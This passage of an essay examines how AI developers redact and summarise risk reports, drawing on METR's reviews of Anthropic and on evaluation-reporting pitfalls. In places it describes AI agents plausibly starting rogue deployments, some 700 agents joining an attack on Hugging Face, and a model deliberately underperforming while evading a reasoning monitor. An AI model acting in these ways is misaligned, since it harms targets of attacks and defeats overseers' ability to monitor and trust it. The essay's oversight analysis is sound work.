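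Correspondence had also mattered in 2025. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review relied on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic was evidently willing to correct itself, but a reviewer who had only read the blacked-out passages might never have raised the question.

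METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time of publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers.

### A report with nothing to unredact

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows that the number of redactions can be a poor measure of how much evidence is withheld. The section had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR again did not review whether Anthropic should have published this evidence.

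The survey was the main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave answers suggesting that it could or probably would be able to. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

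METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary, so it published one review of the original text and another that assumed the correction had been made.

METR had also seen the questionnaire, where the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would therefore have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 1%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and opening statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a danger threshold applied. METR thought this might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

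METR judged that the published evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

### Four companies and a silent exit

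Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which considered whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report.

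Near the top of the report, METR placed what it calls a redaction summary statement, which says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information from any of the companies was important to METR's conclusions. The statement gives readers an outsider's opinion of whether the missing text matters, but it applies only to information that METR itself considered important. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective decision and that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims.

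The companies could also leave the study at any point before they approved the use of their information, and METR would not have disclosed their departure. A company with an alarming private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing. METR's statement covers only what the companies that stayed in the study removed.

METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it admitted that this affected how it designed the study and what it chose to contest. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid an important finding. But it may have accepted some redactions because it didn't think they were worth disputing, even if it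 didn't think they were justified.

### METR's work at OpenAI

METR had used a similar checklist of assumptions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR employee Lucas Sato later said that the public version of the findings omitted details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI.

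Sato wrote that none of these removals affected METR's conclusions or tone. That can be true even though the checklist had affected METR's confidence, because METR could report that OpenAI had answered satisfactorily without quoting the answers. But a careful reader would want to see the wording, because a summary may not distinguish "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" from the much weaker "we are not aware of having done so".

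METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined what OpenAI's agents had done rather than a report that OpenAI had written. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The finding embarrassed OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident quiet. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much OpenAI would let a reviewer publish about a problem that nobody else had noticed.

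METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, also includes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, which found several new weaknesses. The list contains no review of an OpenAI risk report like the reviews METR wrote for Anthropic, so the two companies' redactions can't be compared.

### Just under a factor of two

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the danger that models with access to sensitive systems would act against their developer's wishes. They called their review relatively lightweight because they based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they lacked the kind of extra evidence that had changed METR's judgments in March. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and its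 comments led only to minor changes.

The other review, published on 5 November, found a more important difference between the public and private texts. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

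The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress. The public version clearly stated that the company was below that threshold, while the private version presented it as a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The withheld uncertainty was therefore material even by Anthropic's narrow criterion, because it concerned a point on which the reviewer disagreed.

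It also affects whether outside review is mandatory. Under the policy, a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold, so a company that puts itself just below two doesn't have to seek a review, however much it redacts. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed, based on her reading of METR's findings and the policy. Anthropic has promised its own account of where it stands.

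### When the company redacts the reviewer

On the same day, METR published its most detailed study of a single developer. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that figure.

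This time, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's own report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

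Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR.

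The commercial and race arguments both reasonably justify withholding this evidence, because an account of how a leading developer doubled its pace would come close to showing others how to do it. It is also the evidence outsiders most need. METR's researchers had seen it and still disagreed about how to interpret it, so readers can't assume that they would have reached the same conclusion. A summary figure could be published even though much of the data behind it remained secret. Anthropic's benchmark index implied an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An Anthropic system card had earlier given 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

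### Anthropic's control over what METR published

METR's access grew over the year, and the terms on which it could publish changed as well.

| METR publication | What the company could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redact or veto it | METR reworded one minor point |
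| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redact or veto it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Four-company study, May 2026 | Withhold its non-public information or leave silently | Companies removed some supporting details |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact or veto it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Acceleration study, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

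The study with the deepest access was also the most heavily redacted. A reviewer who spends 11 weeks with a company's internal data could reveal many more secrets than one who reads only a finished report. Deeper access should make the reviewer's conclusions more reliable, but it can also mean that the public sees a smaller share of the evidence behind them.

Newer terms may limit this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access to its systems similar to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that they may say publicly whether they think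 a redaction is justified, as long as they don't reveal its content. McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from this arrangement. An explanation of what is speeding up Anthropic's research doesn't obviously fit any of the three areas, so this kind of evidence may soon test the new terms.

### A small and favourable sample

METR's five reviews cover only four risk reports, all by Anthropic. The company invited the reviews and knew when it chose its redactions that an outsider might publicly criticise them, which probably made it more careful. The mostly favourable findings of 2025 and early 2026 therefore show that a developer can redact a risk report with restraint when someone is checking, but they are poor evidence about developers that have never allowed an outside review.

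METR also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers give it model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. Its published criticisms show that it doesn't just repeat Anthropic's views. But METR can't force a company to take part, and a company could still end METR's access.

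More reviewers would help, and Anthropic has approached several, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But UA.News reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Each new reviewer could also leak information. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

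Nobody has yet published a second reviewer's judgment of the same redactions. Experts reading the same text can disagree, as members of the American biosecurity board did over one of the bird flu papers. A second reviewer might have disagreed with METR about whether Anthropic's compute estimate needed to stay secret, or might have asked for a range.

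## What outsiders can conclude from a redacted or summarized report

Most readers see only the published text, not the material METR saw. Even if every sentence in that text is true, it may reveal very little about whether the model is dangerous, depending on what the developer left out. The developer could have left out the numbers behind a summary, the results of other tests, the test method, or the test conditions.

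### "Below our threshold"

Suppose a developer gives its model 50 hacking tasks and has decided that a model able to solve 70% of such tasks would be dangerous. The model solves 30, or 60%. The developer truthfully writes in its public summary that "the model scored below our danger threshold".

But the 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks the developer could have set, and with a different 50 the model might have solved 26 or 35. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, a common approximation is

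*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the data don't exclude the threshold. A model that could solve 70% of all such tasks would still solve 30 or fewer out of 50 about 8% of the time. If the model had solved 120 tasks out of 200, its score would also be 60%, but the interval would run from 53% to 67%, and a reader could be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. The summary would be the same in both cases, and also if the model had solved only two tasks.

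OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how a reader can use the number of questions to check a score against a threshold. On 108 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% if every refusal counts as a success. OpenAI had set its warning level at 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of 19. Both of Astra's scores are below that level, but the formula above gives an interval of about 36% to 55% for the higher one, which just includes 54%. This result did not affect which safeguards OpenAI used, because Astra exceeded the warning levels on three other tests and OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards anyway.

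Outsiders also need to know what result would cross a threshold. AI Lab Watch's June 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four tests, but OpenAI did not specify what result would have crossed the threshold.

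The developers' general policies don't supply what a redacted or summarized report leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and several companies judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors. A model can stay below a relative threshold like this while becoming more dangerous, if competitors' models become more dangerous too.

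A comparison with human scores can partly make up for a missing threshold. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

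### One good result out of five

A developer can also publish accurate numbers for only some of its tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one safety test, and the developer runs five independent tests. The model will pass all five about 3% of the time (1 in 32), but it will pass at least one about 97% of the time, so the developer will nearly always have a passing result to publish.

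The effect on a reader can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, as in the earlier example about silence, and a safe model passes each test 95% of the time.

| What the developer publishes | Dangerous models that could produce it | Safe models that could produce it | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean result, picked from five tests | 194 | 800 | 19.5% |
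| A clean result on one test that it named beforehand | 100 | 760 | 12% |
| Five clean results from five tests | 6 | 619 | 1% |

The reader put the chance at 20% before reading anything. The hand-picked result barely changes that, while the same result on a test named beforehand lowers it to 12%. Real tests overlap more than the ones in the table. If several of them cover the same laboratory knowledge, a model that passes one will tend to pass the others, so five clean results will be less reassuring than they appear in the table.

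Selection can also happen innocently when developers drop old tests. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded its warning levels, because it thinks they may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. That reason is sensible, but a later system card without those tests would contain fewer alarming results even if the model were no safer.

OpenAI handled two other retired tests well, by publishing Astra's results a final time and explaining what was wrong with the tests. In one, the model had to identify which one of five proteins would bind to a target, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Astra scored 0.0%, against a warning level of 30%. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the test or its scoring. A summary that said only "below the threshold" would have hidden this and sounded reassuring.

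Anthropic was less clear in 2025. According to AI Lab Watch, the company said in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology tests was too easy to rule out danger. When it reported Claude 4's results on those tests, it described the models as below the threshold and did not mention its earlier doubt.

### Low scores and weak effort

A low score may only reflect weak effort by the testers. They may have given the model poor tools, let it stop too early, or marked a correct answer wrong because of its format. Real users can often fix such problems.

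AI Lab Watch collected several cases in which a better method changed the result. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 on part of another research test from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. AI Lab Watch says it picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is.

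If a summary gives a success rate without the number of attempts, the rate could be the chance of success on a single attempt or the chance of at least one success in several. These can differ widely. A model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 80% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, as a hacker usually can.

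The format of the answers can also hide progress. When OpenAI tested o3 on a set of virology questions, it asked the model to choose one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. But when SecureBio, which wrote the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's choice of format isn't evidence that it meant to hide the improvement.

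*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compared OpenAI's report on o3 with Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4, three of the more detailed reports of spring 2025. None fully described how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, gave a sample question, or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion.

A thorough description of the method would still leave some doubt, because a model may underperform on purpose. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows only that it can underperform in this way. Redwood Research,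 an AI safety research group, published an essay arguing that developers' tests of whether models can misbehave covertly are weak, partly because models may underperform on purpose.

Outsiders can therefore conclude more from a high score than from a low one. If a model scores 90% on questions it can't have seen before, it has the ability being tested, even if the testers made little effort to draw it out. If it scores 20%, the reader learns only that it can do at least that well, and would need to know how it was tested to conclude more. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

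### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose a system card states that a model gave useful answers to 3 of 100 dangerous questions. The model may be unable to answer the other 97, or it may be able to answer 77 of them but refuse to. In the second case, the model is much more dangerous if somebody gets around its safeguards.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should test every model with and without its safeguards. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after tricking the model, retraining it to stop refusing, or stealing its weights. A test with safeguards estimates what an attacker could do through the ordinary product. Together, the two results put a model in one of four positions.

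| | It reliably refuses dangerous requests | It often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **It lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to offer online, and perhaps to release for download | Perhaps safe for now, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| **It has dangerous abilities** | Perhaps safe to offer online, if the developer protects the weights and restricts retraining | Not ready for any release |

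A reader who gets only one of the results knows either how much a model knows or how often it complies with dangerous requests, but not both. To show why both matter, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models from 2024 on chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got about 70–75% right on multiple-choice questions that were mild enough not to trigger refusals. On openly dangerous versions of the questions, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. The two models therefore needed different precautions, even though they knew about the same amount of chemistry.

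This was a demonstration more than a safety assessment. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated those versions' knowledge from the mild questions. They also had only 39 dangerous questions, so the confidence interval around GPT-4o's 50% runs from about 34% to 66%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's shorter account of the work, calls its danger thresholds arbitrary.

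Developers could object that one good argument for safety is enough, so if a model can't help with a chemical weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate shows whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model, which may be able to help. A more practical objection is that a developer may have to build a version of the model that never refuses, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can deal with this risk, but the objection has some force for a small company that wouldn't otherwise build such a version.

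A 2025 survey found that only OpenAI's report on o1 compared results with and without safeguards in detail. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude without defining the term, and left out results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although its customers could remove them by retraining the model without restrictions. Meta wrote one sentence on chemical and biological risks, and DeepSeek's report on V3 included no safety tests.

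By 2026, reporting had improved, though unevenly. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks and, for its hardest biological tests, also used a "helpful-only" version that it had not trained to refuse. That version didn't always do better, scoring 0.35 on one protein test where the ordinary model scored 0.40. In May, Anthropic reported hacking results for Claude Opus 4.8 "without safeguards". In June, it judged the biological risk of Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and separately described how well the hacking filters on a related release, Claude Fable 5, detected misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's behaviour with malicious users separately from its dangerous abilities, which is close to the division that Bowen and colleagues wanted.

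Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) is harder to use because it gives results for "some" of its internal safety evaluations and refers readers to an earlier model's card for its testing methods. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page that tracks such documents, Google disclosed that the model had reached its alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level above it. Outsiders can therefore at least place the model between those two levels. There is even less information about DeepSeek's R1 model, for which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no reported biological or chemical tests as of July 2025.

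Outside testers have also gained access to models. Bowen and colleagues found that these testers mostly saw models with safeguards in place, but SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of Astra before its release.

Developers also need to explain how they count refusals. Counting them as right answers raises Astra's virology score from 55.78% to 63.11%. SecureBio left out refused questions and got 57.8% with a pre-release version. A summary could accurately report any of these figures.

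### Three passages from 2026 system cards

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical and biological (CB) weapons but not with new ones. It assessed that the model "does not exceed Mythos 5's CB-relevant risk". From this passage alone, a reader can conclude that Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more dangerous than Mythos 5, but needs the June card to learn how dangerous that is. In that card, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5 could therefore be far below the threshold or very near it.

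Anthropic's web page on a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is another step removed from the evidence. Anthropic states there that it released the model with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. The page contains "select" summaries of evaluations from the system card and refers readers to the card for the rest.

OpenAI's conclusion that Astra has not reached the "Critical" level in biology is easier to examine. A model would reach that level if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI bases its conclusion on four tests, none of which Astra passed.

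| What the model had to predict | Warning level | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will mutate (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 |

A reader can conclude that Astra came fairly close to the warning level on one narrow task and fell well short on the other three. Low scores would show that Astra can't help design a pathogen only if giving such help requires being good at these tasks. OpenAI calls the tasks proxies and the warning levels preliminary. It set the levels partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, admits that setting them was difficult, and expects to change them. The passage supports "we found no sign of Critical ability in four tests" better than "the model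 lacks Critical ability".

The third passage, from the Opus 4.8 card, describes the model without safeguards as "somewhat more capable on most of our cyber evaluations" than its predecessor. The reader learns the test condition and the direction of change, and can infer from "most" that the model did no better on at least one test. But the reader doesn't learn how capable either model is, and small improvements can add up. If five successive models are each 10% better than the last, the fifth is about 61% better than the model that preceded the first, although every card could truthfully report a modest improvement.

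### What a useful summary contains

A developer can remove most of these ambiguities in one paragraph. For the hacking test with 50 tasks, it might publish this:

> The model solved 30 of 50 tasks without safeguards (60%; 95% interval 46% to 74%) and 4 with them. We allowed ten attempts at each task and spent 300 staff hours improving the model's tools. We set a danger threshold of 70% on 2 March, before testing began. These results do not rule out that the model has reached it. We ran five tests of hacking ability and list all the results below. We removed ██████ (details of an unrepaired software flaw, to be published by 1 September). An outside laboratory read the full report and found that nothing we removed would change its conclusion about the risk.

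The paragraph contains no test questions, attack methods or training secrets. The developer already has the sample size and interval, so it can publish them without extra work. To prove that it set the threshold beforehand, it can publish the threshold before the test, or a hash of it if the threshold is sensitive. The hours of effort are a crude measure of quality, but reporting them would reveal if a test took only an afternoon.

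The list of all tests may add the most, because it keeps the developer from showing only a hand-picked result. Readers can't verify that the list is complete, but lying about the number of tests is riskier for the developer than leaving results out. If it writes "we ran five tests" after running nine, an employee who knows about the other four could report the false statement as a breach of a law such as SB 53.

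When a report marks a redaction and gives the reason for it, readers can tell what kind of information is missing. They can learn whether that information matters from an outside reviewer's finding, as they could from METR's reviews of some of Anthropic's redactions. How far they can rely on the finding depends on the reviewer's access. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. The UK's AI Security Institute set a better example in the Astra card by disclosing that its time was limited, that it had not completed its tests of Astra on longer tasks, and that it had not directly tested whether Astra could evade monitoring.

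Some results may be too dangerous to publish even in this form. For these, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the developer publish only whether the model crossed a threshold and give the full results to a government institute, which would write a public summary. That summary would have the same weakness as "below our threshold" unless the institute also stated how confident it was that the model was below the threshold.

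### Could anyone use the full data?

Developers can fairly object that hardly anyone would read complete results. Few people can judge whether a virology question is hard or a hacking test is realistic, and journalists may misread the results. They could easily report a 74% upper limit as a finding that the model is 74% dangerous.

This is a reasonable argument against publishing 10,000 transcripts but a weak one against publishing a sample size. Readers don't need to know virology to see that 30 out of 50 is closer to 70% than 2 out of 50 is. The developer can also prevent some misreadings by explaining what the interval means, as in the example.

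A few capable readers can also help everyone else. Three people made the comparison that put human scores beside Gemini's. SecureBio's retest revealed o3's progress in virology, and outside researchers showed that Meta had badly underestimated its model's hacking ability. Readers of these findings could then draw better conclusions from the original reports without seeing the raw data.

Official evaluators often work to a deadline, but people who read the report after the release can spend months on a test that the developer and its reviewers had to interpret in days. This extra time helps only if the report contains enough detail for readers to notice that something is wrong.
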